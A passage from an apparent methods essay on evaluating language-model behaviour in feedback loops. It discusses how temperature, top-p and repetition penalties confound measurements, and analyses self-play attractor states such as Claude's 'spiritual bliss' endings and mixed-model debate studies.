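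$$I = r_{\text{own, gratitude}} - r_{\text{other, gratitude}} - r_{\text{own, neutral}} + r_{\text{other, neutral}}$$

The interaction here is 55 − 35 − 12 + 10, or 18 points. Of the 45-point difference between 10 and 55, topic alone adds 25, own text alone adds 2, and the remaining 18 appear only when both are present. The evaluator will attribute those 18 points to whichever cause is added second. If the interaction were zero, the order would make no difference.

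One convention is to average each cause's effect over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. Topic then gets 34 points and own text 11. This method splits the interaction equally between the two causes, though nothing in the data requires an equal split. Reporting all four rates is more informative because it shows that the model's own text has little effect on a neutral subject but a considerable effect once the conversation has turned to gratitude.

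## Sampling temperature as a control

A fresh-prompt baseline is comparable with a loop only if both use the same temperature. Temperature changes how often a model shows a behaviour in a single answer, and in a loop it also changes the text the model receives later. Varying the temperature can show whether a pattern depends on token sampling, although other sampling settings can distort the comparison.

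### One choice at different temperatures

If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ at $T=1$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the same rule in terms of logits, the raw scores from which the software computes probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to $e^{y_i}$, where $y_i$ is its logit, so dividing every logit by $T$ has the same effect as raising every probability to the power $1/T$.

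Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40% at temperature 1. Temperature $T$ changes the odds from 1.5 to 1 to $1.5^{1/T}$ to 1. The split becomes about 55/45 at $T=2$, 69/31 at $T=0.5$ and 84/16 at $T=0.25$, and as $T$ approaches 0 the first word always wins. An evaluator who measured the baseline at temperature 1 and ran the loop at 0.25 would see the first word's rate rise from 60% to 84% even if feeding the text back had no effect.

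Rare behaviours change much more in relative terms. Suppose that a single token decides the topic of each turn in the two-state conversation between ordinary topics and topic B.

| Temperature | Chance of moving to B | Chance of moving back | B at turn 30 | B in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 3% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 58% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 74% | 74% |

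Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the long-run odds in favour of B from 10 to 1 to about 100 to 1, but a conversation then takes about 1,000 turns on average to reach B. An evaluator who looked only at turn 30 would find that the pattern had almost vanished and might dismiss it as sampling noise.

### Tokens and whole answers

Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, which is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose we ask a model for a subject to write about, and it answers "Poetry" 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it starts with "The" and continues with "sea", "moon" or "rain", each equally likely. "Poetry" is then the most common answer, since the other three have 20% each.

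At $T=0.5$ the software draws "The" 69% of the time, so the share of "Poetry" falls to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete answers and rescaling them would instead have raised "Poetry" to 57%. With greedy decoding the model never answers "Poetry", because "The" is the more likely first token.

A greedy answer is therefore not necessarily the model's most probable answer, and setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a model equivalent to the learners who always pick the most likely hypothesis. The same problem affects any behaviour that a model can express in many ways. If apologies usually start with an uncommon word, they may become rarer at low temperature even when apologising is the most common response overall.

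### The effect through the context

Temperature also affects a loop indirectly. At low temperature the software draws likely tokens more often, and a context filled with these tokens tends to make the next predictions more certain. G. and Lindsey measured this in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B by having it continue web texts, with 20 continuations at each temperature. As the text grew longer, the model's entropy stayed roughly flat at $T=1$, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature.

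The direct effect of temperature can't easily explain a steady decline in entropy, since the same formula applies at every position. The relation between surprise and entropy that G. and Lindsey fitted suggests a likely cause. At $T=1$ average surprise equals entropy, so nothing systematically pushes entropy up or down in ordinary web text. For the 60/40 choice both are 0.67 nats. Sampling at $T=0.5$ lowers the average surprise under the original probabilities to 0.64 nats, and greedy decoding lowers it to 0.51. Tokens are then slightly less surprising on average than the model's predictions implied, and the next distribution tends to be narrower.

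The curve at $T=1$ may not be flat for chatbots, since entropy at the start of a chat reply fell even when tokens were only as surprising as expected.

Long contexts can also make a model less certain of its next token. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, hid short codes in novels and asked models to retrieve them. Under greedy decoding, the entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 nats with 8,000 tokens of context to 0.37 nats with a million. Temperature has little effect when the model is nearly certain, so the same setting can affect the first turn of a run and the hundredth quite differently. A fair comparison requires using one temperature throughout, but this doesn't keep the amount of randomness equal.

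### Verbatim loops

The most familiar artefact of low temperature is word-for-word repetition of the same passage. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues treated repetitive and bland machine text as a problem of decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text. Their remedy was top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens. Xu and colleagues (2022) added the idea of self-reinforcement. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, models tend to repeat earlier sentences, and each repetition makes the next one more likely.

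Sampling temperature strongly affects how long a repetitive loop lasts. Suppose a model is in a 20-token loop and gives each next token of the loop a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01. At $T=1$, the text completes another cycle 82% of the time and another ten cycles 13% of the time. At $T=0.5$, it completes another ten cycles 98% of the time, while at $T=2$ it completes another cycle only 15% of the time. If self-reinforcement raises the probability of each token from 0.99 to 0.999, the chance of ten more cycles at $T=1$ rises from 13% to 82%. A loop that would otherwise have ended soon can therefore become durable if it survives its first few cycles by chance.

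*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this kind of calculation on real models. It counts a text as looping when the text ends with the same block of up to 64 tokens three times in a row. The context along such a loop is known in advance, so a single set of logits is enough to compute the chance of staying in the loop at 30 temperatures between 0.15 and 2. The paper then compares some of these predictions with the behaviour of 128 sampled continuations. The method takes little compute, but it works only for exact repetition, so it can't show how long a conversation will stay on one topic when the wording changes.

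Engineers have usually dealt with verbatim loops by penalising repetition. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared several of these penalties with their own method, DRY, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They counted how often a new token extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had already appeared.

| Setting | What it penalises | Tokens extending an earlier sequence |
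|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | Any token already used, by a fixed amount | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | Any token already used, more for each use | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | Any token already used, by scaling its logit | 8.3% |
| DRY | Tokens that would continue a repeated sequence | 6.5% |
| No-repeat blocking | Forbids repeated sequences of a set length | 4.3% |

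DRY subtracts $\lambda\beta^{\,n-L}$ from a token's logit, where $n$ is the length of the repeated sequence, $L$ is the length the user allows, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength. With $\lambda=1$, $\beta=2$ and $L=2$, a repeated sequence of five tokens lowers the logit by 8, which cuts a probability of 99% to about 3%. Weidmann and colleagues also tested a placebo that altered the logits equally often but without regard to repeated sequences. It left the rate at 12.1%, so random interference alone did not break the loops.

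Blocking repeats outright reduced looping the most, but on Llama-3-70B it also lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test, presumably because correct answers often need to repeat a phrase. DRY barely lowered accuracy on either test.

### Sampler settings and the measured tendency

These penalties can bias a comparison between a loop and a fresh prompt even when both use identical settings. Suppose the frequency penalty subtracts 0.1 from a token's logit for each earlier use, counted over the whole context, and the word "thank" would have a probability of 50% without the penalty. On a fresh prompt, the word has no earlier uses and keeps that probability. After forty uses, its logit has fallen by 4 and its probability is about 2%. An evaluator could conclude that the model becomes less inclined to express gratitude as the conversation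 continues, when the penalty caused the drop. The model could also keep expressing gratitude in new words, and the penalty would then make the conversation look more varied than the model's own probabilities imply.

Top-p sampling causes a different problem by removing rare behaviours entirely. With $p$ set to 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until they cover at least 90% of the probability, and draws only from those. If three openings have probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, the first two cover 92% and the third never appears. An evaluator would measure a tendency of zero for a behaviour that has a probability of 8% under the model.

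In a loop, this can completely change the endpoint. In the two-state conversation, top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove both the 3% chance of moving to B and the 0.3% chance of moving back. No conversation would ever leave its opening topic, which would look exactly like lock-in.

The effect of top-p sampling also depends on temperature, because most software applies temperature before selecting the candidate tokens. At $T=2$ the three openings have probabilities of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17, so it now takes all three to reach 90%, and the previously excluded behaviour rises from 0% to 17%. According to Roush and colleagues, the widely used programs HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp selects the candidates first. Two laboratories could therefore run the same model with the same temperature and top-p settings and measure different tendencies.

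At one step of a story by Llama-3.1-8B, raising the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=2$ increased the number of tokens kept by top-p sampling at 0.9 from 4 to 51,845. A newer rule, top-nσ, keeps every token whose logit lies within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature divides all logits by the same number, so it scales the gaps between them and their standard deviation equally and leaves the set of candidates unchanged. In the same story, top-nσ kept 3 tokens at both temperatures.

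Roush and colleagues tested what this does to coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, using 100 real software problems. At $T=1$ the agents fixed 33% to 37% of the problems with any sampler. At $T=2$ they fixed none with top-p and 51% with top-nσ. Much of the apparent damage from high temperature therefore comes from the thousands of unlikely tokens that some samplers admit. However, top-nσ with the recommended setting typically keeps only one or two tokens, so an agent can run at a nominal temperature of 2 with hardly any randomness. If a behaviour persists under those conditions, that is only weak evidence that it would persist under more random sampling.

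### Paraphrase cycles

The two-step cycle in repeated paraphrasing is a good test case because Wang and colleagues tried several ways of breaking it. Their default set-up used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.9, but it was already close to greedy because it generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one. If the most likely paraphrase has a 20% chance on each of ten independent draws, it appears at least once 89% of the time. Keeping the most probable candidate therefore acts like a much lower temperature than 0.6. When the researchers picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened.

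They measured its strength as

$$\tau = 1-\text{average of } d(T_i,\,T_{i-2})$$

where $T_i$ is the paraphrase at round $i$ and $d$ is an edit distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that each paraphrase is identical to the one from two rounds earlier. On English sentences, reported values range from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

At higher temperatures, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases differed more from one another but still alternated between two forms. Raising the temperature further produced nonsense rather than varied, readable text. The cycle also persisted when each round used one of four prompts chosen at random, and when GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B took turns paraphrasing. A more demanding prompt that asked for varied grammar lowered $\tau$ from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, while a direct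 paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.

The cycle persists in sampled text, so greedy decoding can't be its only cause. But this doesn't show that models prefer the two forms, because the task itself encourages alternation. Each paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the last text and change its wording, and the text from two rounds earlier already does both. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other tasks that a model can undo, including translation back and forth, where $\tau$ was 0.87. The cycle also persists across models, which is further evidence that the task encourages it. A pattern that four models produce together is weak evidence of what distinguishes any one of them.

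### The telephone game and Kaplanski's temperature test

Perez and colleagues varied temperature for one model, Llama3-8B. Higher temperatures made attractors stronger when the model had to rephrase a text or take inspiration from it, but not when it had to continue the text. They suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints of a strict task, so the model can move toward its attractor more freely, whereas an open task such as continuation has few constraints to loosen.

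A simpler explanation is possible, because their measure of strength rises whenever something erases the influence of the original text. In the two-state conversation, strength over thirty turns rises from 0.03 at $T=0.5$ to 0.63 at $T=1$ and nearly 1 at $T=2$, while B's share in the long run falls from 99% to 74%. The starting topic loses its influence sooner, even though the preference for B weakens. Random changes to a rephrased text could have the same effect. In the continuation task, the original text is gone after one step, so there is little left for temperature to erase. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether texts at higher temperatures gathered more tightly around the attractor or merely lost their connection to the original.

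In an exploratory test with GPT-4o-mini, Kaplanski varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and measured how well the text at step 10 predicted which of twelve clusters a run would occupy near its end. Accuracy stayed between 57% and 61% in dialogues and between 52% and 65% in growing transcripts. Early text therefore remained informative at every temperature tested, and greedy decoding can't explain that.

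The sweep is weaker evidence about the effect of temperature itself. At $T=0.8$, accuracy for growing transcripts was 52% in the reduced version used for the sweep, against 80% in the full-sized experiment. This 28-point difference due to size is about twice the whole range across temperatures. For the dialogue figures, the classifier also seems to have been trained on other runs with related opening prompts. In the full-sized experiment, accuracy fell from 60% to 34% when Kaplanski held out whole groups of prompts. The steady accuracy across temperatures may therefore come mostly from the opening prompts, which stayed the same throughout.

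### What survival leaves open

A pattern that persists across temperatures could still come from the opening prompt, the instruction or the update rule, since these usually stay the same when the temperature changes. For example, a model instructed to end every message with thanks will do so at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.2, whether or not it would without the instruction.

Feedback can also make a pattern resistant to temperature. Suppose a conversation has stayed on one topic for forty turns, and the model now gives 99.9% probability to a token that continues it and 0.1% to a single alternative. At $T=1.5$, the first token still has a probability of 99%. On a fresh prompt it might have had 60%, with feedback accounting for the increase. In the paraphrase experiments, perplexity fell over the rounds and settled near 1.19 for GPT-4o-mini on longer texts, which corresponds to an average probability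 of about 84% per token. A modest rise in temperature changes little in text that predictable. A pattern that persists at a higher temperature could therefore come from a strong tendency or from a weak one that feedback has strengthened.

Sampling from fresh prompts at $T=1$ gives more direct evidence of a tendency. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of something from each of eight broad categories, such as food or sport, and sampled 50 answers to each request. In every category, the assistant model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model did. Low temperature can't explain this, because $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and neither can feedback between turns, because each prompt was fresh. The result still depends on the wording of eight prompts, but it measures a choice among alternatives that may no longer be available late in a conversation.

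A pattern that disappears at higher temperature is equally ambiguous. Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models for verbatim loops. Temperature determined whether a model's susceptibility to looping showed in its output, but the models differed in how susceptible they were.

### Practical limits

At a high enough temperature, the text becomes too incoherent to score. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000-token stories at $T=2$, the stories were gibberish from the first paragraph with top-p sampling. A measured tendency toward gratitude would then fall only because the text no longer expressed anything. Lowering the temperature doesn't prevent all deterioration. At $T=1$, judged quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 over the same length with every sampler that removed unlikely tokens.

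Setting $T=0$ should give the same output every time but often doesn't. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that many commercial services can't guarantee identical output because of small rounding differences in the calculations on graphics processors. If two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks. This may alter one word in a short answer, but in a loop that word enters every later context, and two supposedly identical runs can diverge completely.

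Some services don't let users choose a temperature. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* reports that many chat interfaces use an intermediate value, often around 0.5, without clearly showing it. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models in strategic games at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, except for OpenAI's o1, whose temperature could not be changed in October 2024. The other models' estimated depth of strategic reasoning hardly changed, which is reassuring for those games, but the range was narrow and excluded $T=1$, the setting that leaves a model's probabilities unaltered.

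When a provider hides the temperature setting, an evaluator can still run the baseline and the loop through the same service in the same week, so both probably run at the same temperature. The comparison then holds only for that service, and the evaluator can't tell how much of either rate comes from sampling. Repeating the experiment on an open model helps show whether temperature could matter, but not how much it matters in the hosted one.

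### A sweep design

A practical sweep might use temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 1.3. It should include 1 because that is the only temperature at which the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. The evaluator turns off top-p sampling and all repetition penalties, or records their settings if the service doesn't allow this. If the text becomes incoherent above 1 when every token is allowed, the evaluator can restrict the candidate tokens before applying temperature, but must then do the same at every temperature and in the baseline.

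At each temperature, the evaluator measures the behaviour both in the loop and on fresh prompts, and estimates the stochastic floor, which is the rate at which runs with the same setup end differently by chance. At $T=0$, a hundred runs from the same prompt may be nearly identical, so it is better to start the runs from different prompts.

The evaluator should also decide in advance what counts as coherent. Roush and colleagues call a text healthy if it doesn't end in a loop and every judged section scores at least 6 out of 10 for coherence. Someone studying loops would use only the coherence score, since the rule against looping would discard the texts they want to study. When too many runs fail at one temperature, dropping that whole temperature is safer than dropping only the failed runs, because the runs that stay coherent at high temperature may be the ones that settled on stock phrases.

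Hypothetical results for the share of turns about gratitude might look like this.

| Temperature | Fresh prompt | Turn 30 of the loop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 62% | 61 points |
| 0.6 | 3% | 57% | 54 points |
| 1 | 6% | 49% | 43 points |
| 1.3 | 9% | 41% | 32 points |

The loop exceeds the baseline at every temperature, so low temperature isn't the only cause of the difference. It does enlarge the difference, and in this example it also makes gratitude rarer on fresh prompts. An evaluator who compared the loop at 0.3 with a baseline at 1 would report a difference of 56 points, which isn't the difference at either temperature.

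To find out how temperature enlarges the difference, the evaluator can set the temperature of the history separately from that of the next turn, taking the first 29 turns from runs at 0.3 and generating turn 30 at $T=1$. Suppose 60% of these final turns are about gratitude, compared with 62% when the whole run used 0.3 and 49% when it used $T=1$. Then 11 of the 13 points between the two original conditions come from the history produced at low temperature, and 2 come from sharper sampling of the last turn. With 400 runs in each condition, the 11-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, while the 2-point difference could easily be chance.

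## Two copies of a model in conversation

The best-known pattern from self-play is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which Anthropic (2025) reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's test results. When two copies of the model talked with no set task, they usually moved from discussing consciousness to thanking each other, and then to spiritual language, emoji and silence. Some of Anthropic's tests changed one part of the loop at a time, which gives a first indication of what comes from the model and what comes from the conversation.

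### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal opening prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the instances quickly began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then expressed gratitude and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations were about themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence.

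The 90–100% figure refers to the early topic. For the spiritual ending, Anthropic writes only "most". Later accounts often apply the higher figure to the ending. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, reports the ending in about 100% of open-ended conversations, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports it in more than 90%.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5%. But "every", "word" and "feel" also appeared in all of them, as they probably would in long conversations on any subject. Without counts from equally long conversations about something else, it's hard to know which words are unusually common. Averages can also mislead. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of the 3,000 uses were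 in a single conversation.

When the instances could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual phase. Ending early may be enough to explain why they didn't reach it. If conversations entered that phase at a constant rate and half had entered it by turn 30, the rate would be 2.3% per turn, and only 15% would have entered it by turn 7. Comparing the first seven turns with and without the option to leave would show whether the option also changed the direction of the conversation.

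When automated audits gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it still entered the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. At a constant rate, that is 0.28% per turn, about an eighth of the rate assumed above for open conversations, so a task seems to slow the pattern considerably without preventing it. However, the audits were not ordinary use, because the model's partner was another AI system. In a different experiment in the same card, the auditor was based on Claude. If that was also true here, the audits were close to self-play.

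### Later Claude models

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The opening prompts were different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
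| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%). No model from the 4.5 generation onward produced the spiritual ending. With no cases in 200 conversations, a model's true rate is probably below 1.5%.

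The opening prompts and the number of turns were the same for every model. If the sampling settings were also the same, the differences must come from the models. In that case, the set-up alone can't explain the pattern, because every model's conversations would then end the same way.

However, some of the change between generations may come from the categories used to classify the conversations. Mythos Preview typically opens by asking the other instance what its experience is like, which a different classifier could label as a question about consciousness. Anthropic also describes the spiritual ending narrowly, as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Ko and Geiping quote late lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here" from a ten-turn debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Such an ending is meditative but would not fit Anthropic's description.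 Because the example was selected, it does not show how common such endings are.

All the models had trouble keeping a purpose. Anthropic reports that some conversations began with a small task the models had invented, but this structure faded within a few turns. The models then either tried to end the exchange or fell into repetition. The set-up may well explain why conversations collapse, while the model determines what the collapse looks like. The comparison predates Claude Opus 5, and earlier generations differed so much from one another that newer models may not behave like any of these.

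### Four explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that the model has a stable disposition toward these themes and acts on it whenever it has no other task. Anthropic comes close to this view when it describes the differences between its models as distinct "personalities", but it adds that they may be only trained habits of style.

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander argues that a very small bias accumulates over these conversations. He compares them to an experiment in which users asked ChatGPT to reproduce the same picture again and again. Each copy changed it slightly, and eventually the people in it became caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects a slight bias toward adding diversity, which nobody would notice in a single image. He thinks Claude has a similar bias toward spiritual themes because training for compassion, openness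 and curiosity produced a character that is "kind of a hippie". On his account, Claude still answers a question about flatworm genetics normally, but the bias builds up in a conversation with no set subject.

Other researchers point to drift away from the assistant character that a model learns in training. As Ko and Geiping summarise this work, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that models move away from the assistant character along a particular direction in their internal activity during long conversations, especially reflective ones or those with vulnerable users. On this account, training defines the assistant only loosely, and without a human user the model settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most.

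Finally, the pattern may be an effect of the set-up. The prompt describes the models as free, and their opening messages mention being connected to another AI, so the set-up evidently includes that information too. They have no task and receive no new information, and the software requires them to reply to every farewell.

The four explanations make different predictions, although their holders have not spelled them all out.

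| Explanation | Fresh prompts | Temperature | Opening prompts | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disposition | The model often chooses these themes when it can choose freely | The preference persists over a moderate range | Many different openings lead to the same themes | The model brings the themes to other partners |
| Accumulating bias | The themes are rare, but more common than in other models | The speed of the change varies more than its direction | Distant openings lead there too, but later | The result depends on both models' biases |
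| Drift from the assistant character | The themes are absent until a conversation is long | More randomness may speed up the drift | Practical requests delay it, questions about the model's nature hasten it | A partner who behaves like a user slows it |
| Effect of the set-up | The themes appear if the prompt reproduces the situation | Little change | A different situation gives a different ending | Different pairs collapse in similar ways |

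Changing the temperature is the least useful way to tell the explanations apart, because it affects both the choice of each token and the text the model later receives. Fresh prompts work best, and Anthropic's transcripts include a partial test of this kind. In the sample conversations, Claude Opus 4 brings up its experience as an AI in its first message, when its context contains none of its own text. A feedback loop therefore isn't needed to explain why the topic appears so early. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bias is tiny, at least for prompts like these. Alexander's flatworm question doesn't let the model choose a subject, so it wouldn't reveal even a strong tendency.

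The spiritual ending is a better candidate for accumulation, because it comes later and conversations that stop early usually don't reach it. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the intensity increases gradually or the conversation suddenly switches from one topic to another, as in the two-state example. Scoring the spiritual language at each turn of each run would help show which happens.

Anthropic's monitoring gives a rough idea of how often something similar happens with real users. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations with an intermediate version of Claude Opus 4 for signs of extreme happiness and found 1,787. About 3.9% of those, or about 70 conversations, were grouped under recursive philosophical exploration of consciousness, which is 0.03% of all the conversations screened. This figure isn't a baseline for an open prompt, because users chose most of the subjects and the screening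 would have missed any calm discussion of consciousness.

In another of Anthropic's tests, a user replaced the second copy and repeatedly sent Claude Mythos Preview only the word "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, the model usually began a story or a series of facts and made it more elaborate for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The user contributed no ideas, so neither the escalation nor the collapse requires a second copy that amplifies the first. In anecdotal testing of the same kind, Claude Opus 4 listed fun facts about each number. If that result holds up over long conversations, repetition alone doesn't produce the spiritual ending in Opus 4. That ending may also require a partner that matches the model's tone, or an opening that invites reflection.

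### Debates in self-play and mixed pairs

Ko and Geiping provide the most detailed data on conversations between different models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, the death penalty and space colonisation. In the main experiment, they instructed one participant to support a position and the other to oppose it. Some debates were self-play, in which a model debated a copy of itself, and others paired two different models. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, and its debates lasted ten turns.

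The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style. They subtracted the average embedding for the response's topic, so that a response about zoos could be compared with one about school uniforms for manner instead of subject. They then looked at where the embeddings of each model's last responses lay.

To measure separation, let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance between model A's endpoints and their centre, and let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The separation score uses the nearest other model:

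$$S(A)=\frac{\min_{B\neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's endpoints lie further from the nearest rival's than their own spread. But every possible set of endpoints scores above 1. If $D$ is the distance between the two centres, then

$$d^2(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+D^2$$

and therefore

$$S(A)=1+\frac{W(B)+D^2}{W(A)}$$

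The fraction can't be negative, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models score lower: Nemotron, Grok 4.1 (1.55), GPT-4.1 nano (1.81) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.84). For each of them, the nearest other model is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are tightly grouped. The score therefore depends heavily on which group is tighter. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are nearest to each other, so the gap between centres is the same for both, but Gemini Flash scores 4.08 and GPT-4o mini 2.05.

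A low score doesn't prove that two models are indistinguishable either, since a tight group can sit inside a broad one and still be recognisable. Silhouette scores are better evidence. They run from −1 to 1 and compare each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. In a two-dimensional projection, grouping by model gives 0.066 and grouping by topic gives −0.032. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels, shows that the score for models is unlikely to be due to chance. So the models differ, but their groups overlap a great deal. The topic score means little because the researchers had already subtracted what responses on the same topic have in common.

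In most of the models, runs that start from different topics do not converge. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics fell for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 but grew for the other five, by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attractor in the sense used here should draw runs from different starting points closer together, so Ko and Geiping describe broad regions rather than single points.

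### Is the pattern "model-intrinsic"?

Ko and Geiping conclude that self-play exposes "model-intrinsic conversational basins", and they ran two checks to support this. In the first, they gave both participants the neutral role of discussant instead of opposing roles, and the models still moved to different regions. In the second, they repeated some of the self-play debates with three random seeds, and the runs returned to similar regions.

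The first check makes it unlikely that adversarial roles cause the differences between models. The second is evidence against lock-in, which would have led repeated runs to different outcomes. However, three seeds in selected settings is a small sample, and the researchers compare the results mainly by eye. Both checks keep a shared instruction to contribute thoughtful opinions to an online forum. They also keep the loop, so neither can establish how the models would differ without feedback.

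The paper reports no baseline without interaction. Ko and Geiping could have had each model answer the opening message once, or twenty separate times, and compared those answers in the same way. Models write in recognisable styles, so some of the separation at turn 20 may already exist in a single answer. The plotted trajectories start in a shared region and then move apart, but the experiment's design may account for the shared start. Six models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, probably because turn 1 is the opening text they all receive.

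Their scores for conversational traits are more informative. GPT-OSS-20B rated how much of each message commented on the conversation itself, and a separate classifier rated gratitude. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the table compares turns 1–3 with turns 18–20.

| Model | Comments on the conversation, early | Late | Gratitude, early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 0.005 | 0.101 |
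| Qwen 3.5 | 0.021 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Nemotron | 0.035 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.007 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.183 |

Claude Haiku comments on the conversation more than the other models from the start, but most of the difference develops later. An evaluator who used only fresh prompts would find the small initial tendency and miss the large effect. The term "model-intrinsic" is reasonably well supported for this one format if it means that a model responds to a long debate in a characteristic way, but not if it means that the model behaves this way without a loop. "Model-specific under this protocol" would be a safer description.

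Gratitude scores rose sharply in four of the six models, most of all in GPT-4o mini, even though the debates were about public policy. Mutual thanks late in a conversation may therefore be common among assistant models. In the Claude Opus 4 case, only the spiritual language that followed the thanks may need an explanation specific to Claude.

### What mixed pairs add

When two different models talked to each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints they reached when each talked to a copy of itself on the same topic. The change ranged from 68.0% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

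To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping measured each model's pull toward its partner. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the self-play endpoints on a topic and $m_A$ is A's endpoint when paired with B, the pull is

$$\alpha=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means A did not move toward B's self-play endpoint, and 1 means it moved the whole way in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.665, and Claude Haiku the lowest, 0.266. Claude Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play.

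Chance can make $\alpha$ positive even when the partner has no influence. Suppose A's self-play endpoint falls at random one unit to the left or right of its usual position, and B's lies two units straight ahead of that position. If A repeats its self-play debate, the average $\alpha$ is 0.2, because the first endpoint was off to one side by chance and a new one tends to be nearer the middle, which is also toward B. The researchers could estimate this effect by calculating $\alpha$ for repeated self-play runs. The effect would not change the 23.6% figure in the same way. It makes Claude Haiku's low value more notable, since Haiku's endpoints vary more than those of most of the other models.

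These results fit the explanation that models have different habits, some of which spread more easily than others. They also suggest that the set-up alone isn't responsible, because different pairs in the same format reached different endpoints. But the results come from debates with Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody in these studies paired Claude Opus 4 with another model in an open conversation, so the prediction most relevant to the spiritual ending remains untested.

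### An informal survey of many models

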